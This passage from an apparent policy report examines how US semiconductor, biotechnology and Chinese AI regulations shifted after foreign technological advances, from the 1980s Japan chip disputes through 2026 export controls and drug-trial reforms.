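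### Trade pressure and research money

In 1986 the United States got Japan to agree to open its chip market and to stop its companies from selling chips below cost. The United States soon decided that Japan was breaking the agreement, and in April 1987 Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. American chipmakers had lobbied for protection because of Japanese competition, so their lobbying was part of how that competition affected policy.

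The government also paid for research. SEMATECH, which started in 1987, was a partnership between 14 American chipmakers and the Defense Department to improve manufacturing methods. SEMATECH planned to spend about $200 million a year, half of it from federal, state and local government, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) traces SEMATECH's cooperative structure partly to Japan's VLSI program. A 1987 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned that the decline of American chipmakers might threaten national security.

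SEMATECH looks much like the response to Sputnik, which also brought new money and a new institution but no cut to safety rules. The National Academies put the federal contribution at a total of about $850 million. In 1994, after American companies had regained the largest share of the world chip market, SEMATECH's board decided to stop taking federal money after fiscal year 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

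### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

On October 23, 1986, Japan's Fujitsu announced that it would buy control of Fairchild for $200 million. Fairchild's former engineers had founded Intel and much of the rest of Silicon Valley, but the company was losing money and had invited the bid. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige opposed the sale as a threat to national security. Treasury, the State Department and most of the administration's economists wanted to allow it.

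The government had almost no legal means of stopping Fujitsu from buying Fairchild. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials from several departments, could investigate a purchase but not block it. The president could use emergency powers, but only by declaring a national emergency, which one senator compared to a declaration of hostilities against the buyer's country. Officials who opposed the sale encouraged the Justice Department to widen its antitrust review, and one later told the Los Angeles Times that they had done everything legal to delay it. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987, and an American competitor bought Fairchild for about half the price.

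Fairchild was already foreign-owned at the time of the bid. Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, had bought it in 1979 without this kind of opposition. This suggests that officials feared Japan's strength in chips more than foreign ownership, although Fairchild's situation had also changed since 1979.

Senator James Exon then proposed giving the president clear authority to block foreign takeovers. The Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006) describes how the administration narrowed his bill. The first version covered threats to "essential commerce" as well as national security, and even Baldrige accused Exon of "trying to kill a gnat with a blunderbuss." After the White House threatened to veto the entire trade bill, Congress limited the power to national security. The provision became law in August 1988 as the Exon-Florio amendment.

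The amendment meets the three checks fairly well. It followed the Fairchild dispute, and its supporters cited Japanese takeovers. But a British investor's attempt to buy the tire company Goodyear had also alarmed Congress, and a weak dollar was making American companies cheap for all foreign buyers. The government also rarely used its new power to block deals. By 1991 CFIUS had reviewed more than 500 deals and recommended blocking one. In that case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), President George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state company to give up a Seattle maker of aircraft parts.

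### Toshiba and the Soviet submarines

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union huge computer-controlled machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computer controls. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, the group of American allies that restricted sales of military technology to communist states. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* describes how Japan's trade ministry received false papers that listed a simpler model, which the rules allowed, and a civilian customer.

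The sale became a public scandal in 1987. Pentagon officials blamed it for making Soviet submarines much harder to detect, although those submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that July that one proposal in Congress would have kept all Toshiba products out of the United States for two to five years. The 1988 trade law that contained Exon-Florio was narrower, banning Toshiba Machine's products for three years and barring its parent company from most federal contracts for the same period.

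A US government paper in the CIA (1987) archive records that Japan and Norway had both strengthened their export laws by September 1987. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. It also enforced the rules much more strictly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*.

Here the event clearly led to the tighter rules, but the two governments acted under pressure from an ally that was threatening their companies, not out of a sudden fear of Soviet submarines. In a September 1987 statement, Reagan blamed weak national export controls more than the two firms (Reagan Library, 1987). An equally large Soviet advance that didn't involve an illegal sale might not have changed Japanese law.

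### The October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips and to equipment for making advanced chips. Exporters now needed licenses, which officials would usually refuse. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

BIS said that China was using such chips to modernize its military and monitor its citizens. The U.S. government thought it was ahead when it adopted this policy. Three weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

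No famous Chinese AI breakthrough came before the controls. In July 2022, the analysis firm TechInsights found an advanced Chinese-made chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, but this sign of progress in chipmaking attracted little public attention. The large AI shock came after the controls, and it was an American advance that shocked China. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, according to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

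### Huawei's phone and the October 2023 revision

On August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, the Chinese company Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made its main processor with a 7-nanometer process. The number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more advanced processes. The Taiwanese company TSMC had started mass-producing 7-nanometer chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind, but the US controls were supposed to stop China from making chips this advanced.

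Raimondo told a House committee in September that she was "upset" by the news but had no evidence China could make such chips in large numbers. Republican committee chairs demanded an end to all technology exports to Huawei and SMIC. BIS tightened its controls on October 17, seven weeks after the phone went on sale.

The United States had been planning to tighten its export controls before the phone appeared. In late June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department was considering new limits on AI chips for China. That same week Reuters reported that the United States also intended to keep more Dutch chipmaking equipment from certain Chinese factories. Both reports said action was expected as early as July, so there is no sign the phone sped up the revision. It could have affected details that officials settled in September, but it isn't needed to explain the main changes.

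The most important change closed a gap that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had been using since November 2022. The first rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions that exchanged data more slowly, including the H800. The revised rule dropped the test of data-exchange speed and relied mainly on a processing score, which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It restricted any data-center chip that scored 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips that had high performance for their size.

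Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is therefore 148 × 16, or 2,368, which was too low for the new limits to apply.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Restricted in April 2025, then allowed under license from that summer |
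| H200 | About 15,800 | Allowed under license after a decision in December 2025 |

The phone is more likely to have influenced the next large tightening, in December 2024, when BIS restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and added 140 entities to its trade blacklist, including factories it linked to Huawei. But by then 15 months had passed, and officials had also seen how Chinese companies were getting around the earlier rules.

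### An environmental exemption for chip plants

President Joe Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act on October 2, 2024. It exempted many subsidized chip plants from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions to fund a project. A plant could qualify in any of three ways:

- Construction began by the end of 2024.
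- Its only federal support under the program was a loan or loan guarantee.
- Federal aid covered no more than 10 percent of its cost.

This did loosen a domestic rule. Chip plants use large amounts of water and many toxic chemicals, and environmental groups objected that nearby residents would lose a chance to learn about the dangers and ask for changes. But the plants still had to obey air and water pollution laws. Most privately funded plants had never needed this kind of federal review. Congress was removing a requirement that its own subsidies, in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, had triggered.

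The sponsors argued that reviews could delay construction for years. They also wanted more American jobs and less dependence on foreign chips, which they described as a matter of national security. Competition with China was therefore part of the case for the law, but so were the risk of relying on Taiwan and the 2021 chip shortage, which forced carmakers to stop production. Senators introduced the bill in July 2023, the month before Huawei's phone came out. The law is evidence that long-running rivalry can help weaken a domestic protection, but not that a sudden breakthrough did so here.

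### From the H20 to the H200

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 renewed the argument over chip exports. The leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the White House to consider further controls on the chips DeepSeek used. The Internet Governance Project replied that controls were making Chinese companies more competitive. When asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, President Donald Trump said no and called it "a very good development."

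In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Some officials had already wanted to restrict the H20 under Biden, so DeepSeek can't fully explain the decision, but it gave them a much stronger argument.

The administration reversed itself in July and said it would license the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. He also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

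On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200's processing score is 6.7 times the H20's. Bloomberg reported that officials saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. If that account is right, Huawei's progress helped persuade the government to loosen an export control aimed at China. This is the opposite of what happened with Japan, but it makes sense because withholding a product does little good once the rival can make its own.

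### The position in late 2026

BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026, with a rule that took effect on November 19. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centers without importing any. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, which is equal to about 760 H200 chips.

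The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system. The repealed parts include a control on exporting the trained parameters of AI models. The November rule therefore loosens some export controls while tightening those aimed at China.

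The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), names no Chinese model or chip, although Kimi K3 had come out only four months earlier. Morrison Foerster point to other pressures, including worldwide concern about chips being diverted to China and predictions that Congress would investigate the administration's handling of it. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said Washington had long wanted tighter controls and was using a controversy over Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang as a pretext. Global Times is Chinese state media, but the claim that Washington already wanted tighter controls is plausible, given how long officials had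 been debating them.

Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was also divided over chip sales, and that it announced the rule in the same week that Trump was due to visit China. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had meanwhile stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. Chinese buyers therefore lost access to chips that the US government was still willing to license, a change that can't be seen from the rules alone.

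### Why the same shock supports both sides

DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. People who favor tighter controls see this as proof that the rule had a loophole. They argue that DeepSeek did well because it could still buy good chips, and that it would have done better with more. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money.

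Opponents cite the same DeepSeek model as evidence that the controls failed. DeepSeek had fewer and slower chips than its American competitors but nearly caught up by using them efficiently. If the controls mainly lead Chinese companies to do without American chips, they reduce Nvidia's sales and send customers to Huawei. The two sides had disagreed in the same way over Huawei's phone in 2023, when supporters of the controls asked why SMIC still had the equipment to make the phone's processor and opponents asked what the controls had achieved.

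The two sides disagree about what China would have built without the controls. Neither the phone nor the model can settle this, because a country can make rapid progress even while controls slow it down. Growth in Chinese chipmaking since 2022 doesn't settle it either, because China had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. Better evidence would be how much computing power Chinese developers have, what they pay for it, and which projects they delay for lack of it. Until officials have that evidence, they can cite almost any Chinese advance as support for the export policy they already prefer.

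## Biotechnology: recombinant DNA, cloning and embryo editing

The rules that changed in the chip cases mostly concerned trade, investment and competition between companies. Biotechnology is a more direct test of whether competition between countries weakens safety regulation, because many of its rules protect patients, laboratory workers and the public from physical harm. The United States has relaxed some of these rules while worrying about foreign competitors, and has tightened others within days or months of a foreign breakthrough. Whether it relaxed or tightened them seems to have depended less on who made the advance than on whether American leaders wanted the United States to have the technology.

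### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. Researchers in California showed how to do this in 1973. The next year, a group of leading American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched precautions to the presumed danger of each experiment. Physical precautions ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one suitable for the deadliest germs. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as putting genes for powerful toxins into bacteria. Other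 federal agencies adopted the same rules for the scientists they funded. Private laboratories did not have to follow the rules, though most industries chose to, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

In 1977 Congress considered extending federal rules to everyone doing recombinant DNA research. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes a bill from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that many researchers had themselves asked Congress for uniform national rules that spring because they feared a patchwork of local ones. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Harvard and MIT had already paused some experiments at the request of the Cambridge city council, which then allowed the work under standards slightly stricter than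 NIH's.

The scientists turned against Kennedy's bill once they saw it, partly because non-biologists would have held six of the commission's 11 seats. Congress remained divided and passed no law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. This case meets McConnell and 't Hart's possibility principle because a strict law was a realistic option that Congress did not take.

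NIH then relaxed its own guidelines. The December 1978 revision exempted about a third of experiments and lowered the precautions for many others, and NIH made deeper cuts to the rules in the early 1980s. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time of the revision, mentions in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he took the proposed revisions to China in June 1978, so he evidently did not regard China as a competitor to guard against.

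### New evidence or foreign competition?

The case for relaxing the guidelines rested mainly on new evidence. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that foreign DNA could not turn K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic strain. Some of the biologists who had called for the 1974 pause wrote that they had changed their minds. By 1978 American scientists had carried out more than 250 studies with the technique and seen no sign of harm. To test a dangerous scenario, NIH researchers fed mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and the mice did not become infected.

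Competition mattered too, but much of it was between Americans. In 1978 several American teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team needed a P4 laboratory and had to borrow one at Porton Down in England. Genentech, a California start-up, built the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, which let it avoid the strictest precautions, and it won the race. By then scientists complained at least as much that the rules slowed them down as that the rules exaggerated the danger.

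Several industrial countries relaxed their recombinant DNA rules at about the same time. They may have been undercutting one another or responding to the same evidence. NIH's decisions favor the second explanation. It lowered its requirements most for experiments that had come to look harmless, kept special reviews for work with toxin genes, and in 1982 rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. It would have had less reason to be so selective if it had mainly feared falling behind other countries.

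Alarm about Japan came too late to explain most of the relaxation. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984), a report to Congress, compared the United States with Japan and four European countries. It found that the United States was not assured of keeping its lead, because Japan and other countries were investing heavily. But it ranked safety regulation in the middle of the factors that would determine competitiveness, below finance for companies, public research money and trained staff. SUNS (1985) reported that in October 1985 a Commerce Department official still called the United States the world leader, but warned that Japan had obtained 60 percent of the 2,400 biotechnology patents granted from 1977 to 1981. The National Academies quote Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly, who called the American lead "fragile" and observed that some rival governments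 had changed their research guidelines to help their companies.

The Reagan administration responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework, which divided biotechnology products among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture under existing laws. One of its aims was to avoid holding back a young industry. It also settled who would review outdoor releases of engineered organisms. In 1984 a judge had blocked a field test because NIH had approved it without properly studying the environmental effects. The framework was milder than Kennedy's bill but stricter on outdoor releases than the rules it replaced.

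### Dolly and the Korean embryos

On February 22, 1997, news broke that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had created Dolly, a clone of an adult sheep. Ten days later President Bill Clinton banned federal funding for cloning human beings and asked private researchers to hold off. He called the issue "a matter of morality and spirituality as well" as of science.

This case links a foreign breakthrough to a stricter domestic rule more clearly than any case in space or chips. The order cited the news and came only ten days after it, which left little time for other causes. But the rule was also easy to make. A 1996 law already barred federal money for most research on human embryos, no American company was about to offer reproductive cloning, and nobody in Washington proposed racing Britain to clone the first baby. Congress never managed to extend the ban to private laboratories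 because members disagreed about whether scientists could clone embryos for research, even when they agreed about cloning babies.

That disagreement became more important in 2004 and 2005, when the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported making stem cells from cloned human embryos. Many American scientists envied the result because such cells might one day supply replacement tissue for patients. They blamed President George W. Bush for holding them back, since he had limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research since 2001. Five days after Hwang's second paper appeared in May 2005, the House voted to loosen those limits, though its leaders had promised the vote months earlier.

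Bush did not want the United States to win this race. "I worry about a world in which cloning becomes acceptable," he said that week, and in July 2006 he vetoed the bill. By then, investigators at Hwang's university had found that Hwang had fabricated his results. For more than half a year, many Americans had believed that a foreign country led in a valuable technology, but the federal rule did not change.

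### The first edited embryos

In April 2015 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first report of gene editing in human embryos. The team had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to repair the gene behind beta thalassemia, a blood disorder. It chose 86 embryos that had an extra set of chromosomes and so could not have become babies. Of these, 71 survived the procedure, and the team tested 54. CRISPR had cut the gene in 28 of those tested, but only four carried the intended repair. The team also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA.

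On April 29 NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that the agency would not fund gene editing in human embryos. He said that people almost universally viewed altering embryos for clinical use as "a line that should not be crossed." His statement changed little, because the 1996 law already covered this research. That December Congress went further by passing a rider (a provision attached to a spending law) that stops the FDA from acknowledging an application for a clinical trial using embryos with inheritable genetic changes. Since nobody can legally start such a trial without FDA review, the rider works as a ban. It lasts only as long as the spending law, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly.

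The Chinese paper was one of several causes of the rider. American scientists and gene therapy executives had published calls for restraint in March 2015, a month before the paper. The rider also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which prevents some inherited diseases by using a little DNA from a third person. Britain had voted to allow that technique in February 2015. Britain also reacted differently to embryo editing, and in February 2016 its fertility regulator licensed a London laboratory to edit embryos for research, on condition that nobody implanted them.

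Eight months later, Chinese doctors became the first to inject a patient with CRISPR-edited cells, in a lung cancer trial. Carl June, an immunologist involved in a planned American trial, predicted that this would set off "Sputnik 2.0". The technique and the country were the same as in 2015, but this time Americans talked about catching up. They caught up without any prompt loosening of the rules. NIH proposed in 2018 to stop reviewing individual gene therapy trials, but because, it said, the FDA already reviewed them.

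### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. For China this was a domestic scandal, not a rival's advance. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and within days the science ministry ordered the work to stop. In January 2019 provincial investigators reported that he had forged ethics documents and sought personal fame. That December a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

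China had barred implanting edited embryos since 2003, but only in guidelines without serious penalties. In 2020 it amended its criminal law to punish implanting edited or cloned embryos with up to seven years in prison, and its new civil code required medical research on genes and embryos to respect the law, human health and ethics. The 2015 paper had shown the same basic capability, but China passed these laws only after the babies, the forged documents and the embarrassment abroad, so the capability alone evidently wasn't enough to make it act.

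Other countries mostly kept the restrictions they had, and no major power's government tried to be the first to produce healthier edited babies. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee, and in March 2019 scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium on editing babies. In the United States, a House subcommittee dropped the embryo rider from its draft budget in 2019, but the full committee restored it in June. By then, He Jiankui's experiment was the standard example of what the rider was meant to prevent.

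### Catching up with Chinese drug trials

American officials want to beat China in developing new medicines. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, reported that China had pulled ahead in key areas of the life sciences, according to Axios' *China is beating U.S. in biotech advances, report warns* (2025). The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years and simpler routes to market, as BioSpace's *Commission Warns China is ‘Dangerously Close’ to Overtaking US Biotech* describes.

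NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) turns the second request into 22 options for medical products. One would let the FDA halt a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, only for a credible safety concern. Such trials can already legally begin 30 days after a developer notifies the FDA, unless the agency objects, which some people the commission consulted had not known. Other options would tighten oversight, for example by expanding inspections overseas. The commission also objects that the 1986 Coordinated Framework has not kept pace with science, as Bergeson and Hutton report. In June 2026 its chair said that regulatory streamlining was among the ideas the government had not yet carried out, according to IANS's *China outpacing US in biotech race* (2026).

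Congress acted sooner against Chinese companies. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients from using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" (Goodwin, 2025). The 2024 bill named five companies, but the final law names none (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The White House budget office must publish the first list of companies of concern by December 18, 2026 (National Law Review). In October 2026, the Treasury proposed screening or banning some deals with Chinese life sciences companies, but the proposal exempts drug companies' licensing deals (Owens and Bettelheim, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*, 2026).

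The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, announced a program to speed up early trials in June 2026. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) says that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021, and that in 2024 China registered 39 percent of all clinical trials. In response, the FDA is reducing the evidence it expects before a drug's first test in people:

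- Developers need to show only that a drug stays stable for the length of the trial, and not for longer.
- For some drugs, safety tests in one animal species could replace tests in two, or other methods could replace the animals.
- Makers of gene and cell therapies could reuse evidence from earlier products that they made or delivered in the same way.

HHS expects the changes to save developers six to 12 months. Some only correct developers who had been submitting data that the FDA never required. Cutting animal tests would reduce the FDA's requirements, but it need not make trials more dangerous if the tests were poor predictors of harm in people. In September 2026 the FDA also opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. According to the FDA (2026), faster trials in China and Australia threaten American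 leadership in science.

Officials have thus cited foreign competition as a reason for easing domestic safety rules more plainly here than in any of the space or chip cases. The evidence on the other two checks is weaker. Many of the changes are still drafts or pilots, including guidance on animal tests from December 2025 and May 2026, and no sudden Chinese breakthrough came before them. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that the government reported in 2010 that more than half of clinical trial sites were abroad. Congress had already removed a legal requirement for animal tests in 2022.

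FDA review also accounts for only part of the delay. The FDA has 30 days to object to an application, about as long as regulators in China and Australia take. HHS attributes up to 13 more months to ethics reviews and contract negotiations, which the FDA's new data rules would not shorten.

### From envy to alarm

American opinion of Chinese trials changed in the summer of 2026, when journalists revealed that three patients, two of them children, had died in Chinese studies of gene editing and cell therapy. All three were in trials that hospitals start themselves, which health authorities oversee instead of the stricter drug regulator. Caixin Global's *Patient Deaths in China Trials Spur U.S. Demand for FDA Scrutiny* (2026) calls the reaction a sharp reversal, because Americans had treated this system as a model of speed. The FDA's budget plan for 2027 had proposed a new route to trials based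 partly on it.

In August two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless it had inspected the trial site in the previous 12 months. The agency made only 46 such inspections in China between 2012 and March 2023, so the demand would exclude most Chinese data. According to PharmaVoice, the members also complained in their letter that the FDA had reportedly cleared one of the therapies for American trials before its maker publicly reported the death. Bollyky (2026) had told Congress in July, in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, that a 2008 change in FDA rules on foreign data had helped move trials to China, and warned that the agency could not effectively oversee them there.

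Critics were suspicious of Chinese trials before the deaths, but the deaths gave them specific cases to cite. In May the House Appropriations Committee had already approved nonbinding language against accepting trial data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026), BioCentury judged that a related investigation rested on weak evidence and on ethical problems that also occur elsewhere.

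The US has kept easing its rules despite the alarm. The FDA opened its pilot less than a month after the letter. In November the House Select Committee on China published a report on how to prevent trials from being moved to China to escape American rules and ethical standards. The committee's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee's Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) includes a statement from the investor Joe Lonsdale, who asks for both tougher treatment of Chinese drug companies and faster FDA approval at home.

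China, meanwhile, tightened the system that Americans had envied. Since May 1, 2026, hospitals have had to register studies of gene editing and cell therapy and publicly disclose information about them, or face heavy penalties. Industry insiders told Caixin Global that most advanced trials had stopped. The three deaths occurred before the rules took effect but became public afterward, so the publicity did not cause the change.

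### A research ban that was not about a rival's lead

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready. Such research can make germs deadlier or more contagious. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) cites COVID-19, weak oversight under the previous administration, and American funding of research in China. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* links the order to the claim that the pandemic began in a laboratory. The order was a response to fear of an accident rather than fear of Chinese scientists getting ahead, so it is not evidence that a rival's breakthrough tightens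 rules.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere and of any life sciences research in countries of concern. The administration released this detailed policy almost 11 months after its own deadline. An independent body must review proposals that might fall under the ban, and scientists who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded research, as doing so would require a new law. Still, the administration tightened a domestic safety rule in biotechnology while easing drug trials to compete with China.

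### What separates the two groups

| Development | Did US leaders want the capability at home? | Main worry | US domestic safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Yes | Escaped bacteria, then lost industry | Looser from 1978 |
| Dolly, 1997 | Not for people | Cloned babies | Tighter |
| Korean cloned embryos, 2004–2005 | The president did not, but many in Congress did | Destroying embryos | Unchanged |
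| Edited Chinese embryos, 2015 | Not for babies | Inherited changes | Tighter |
| Chinese drug trials, 2025–2026 | Yes | Lost trials and investment | Looser, partly in draft |

The explanation that best fits these cases is whether leaders want to win. This is hard to separate from moral alarm, because people who think an act is wrong rarely want their country to do it first. The British case helps a little because it shows that the technology didn't dictate a ban. Britain's regulator found the same embryo experiments acceptable for research and licensed them under strict conditions. Bush's veto shows that moral objections can outweigh envy of other countries' progress, but only when someone who holds them has the power to block a change.

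Visible danger is a less reliable explanation. Dolly harmed nobody, and the embryos in the 2015 experiment could not have developed into people. The 2026 deaths happened in a rival's hospitals and led mainly to demands for controls on Chinese data. A death at home has had more effect on domestic rules. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, the FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials and regulators demanded closer monitoring elsewhere. The United States led the field at the time and wanted to keep its lead.

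Commercial stakes also differed. Drug companies stand to gain from quicker trials, whereas the bans on cloning and embryo editing cost American industry almost nothing when the government adopted them. In 2015 some gene therapy executives even wanted restraint because they feared that a scandal over edited babies would discredit their treatments for patients. Industry's stake may now be growing. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million to develop embryo editing, so the rider now obstructs a company with investors.

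## China's AI rules after ChatGPT and after DeepSeek

American officials mostly loosened safety rules for biotechnologies they wanted their own country to have. China's leaders want to lead in AI, but they added rules for companies after November 2022, when OpenAI's ChatGPT showed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind. They softened a strict draft regulation in July 2023, but the softened version was still China's first binding regulation written specifically for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). China has kept adding rules since DeepSeek narrowed the gap in January 2025, mostly for reasons other than renewed confidence.

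### The confidence cycle

In July 2025, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that Chinese AI policy swings with how technologically strong the country's leaders feel. Leaders who feel weak treat AI as a source of growth and loosen their control over it, then tighten control again once they feel strong. High economic growth also makes strict rules easier for leaders to accept. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

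Until early 2020, China saw itself as catching up. A 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, local governments competed to subsidize AI companies, and there was hardly any regulation. The economy grew about 6.5 percent a year. Chinese startups received 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, up from 11 percent in 2016.

From 2020 to late 2022, many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up, and the government cracked down on technology companies. It halted payments company Ant Group's stock market listing and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content, wrote two AI regulations. The first took effect in March 2022 and covered the algorithms that recommend news, videos and products. The second took effect in January 2023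 and required labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for deepfake services. Economic growth fell to 2.3 percent in 2020 and rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021.

The third period began with ChatGPT and lasted until early 2025. Economic growth dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022 and recovered to 5.4 percent in 2023, while youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The government softened its draft regulation on generative AI and postponed a comprehensive AI law.

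The fourth period began with DeepSeek's R1 model. Confidence returned, but the economy stayed weak. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI startups fell by almost 50 percent in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control but did not predict that it would last, because the weak economy gave leaders a reason to hold back.

In this account, confidence explains the timing of regulation better than growth does. In the first period the economy grew steadily while leaders felt behind, and the crackdown began in 2020, the year with the lowest growth of any Singer and Sheehan cite. This conflicts with their claim that confidence and growth moved together until 2025. However, their evidence of confidence is largely what Chinese companies had achieved, such as dominating the world market for facial recognition, rather than a record of what leaders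 thought.

The crackdown also had causes outside technology. It coincided with President Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality and the run-up to the party's hundredth anniversary, and it destroyed much of the private tutoring industry, which had nothing to do with China's position in AI. The first period is also a weak test of the theory, because the technology was new and there were few rules to loosen. The change after ChatGPT is therefore the best test so far.

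### The 2023 measures, clause by clause

The CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. In July it issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15. The table compares the two texts. It draws on comparisons in the Library of Congress' *China*, Jia and Wang's *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (2023), and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, and on Singer and Sheehan's account of the draft.

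| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No explicit exemption for research or in-house use | Exempts organizations that don't offer the service to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment by the CAC | All providers, before they serve the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilize society |
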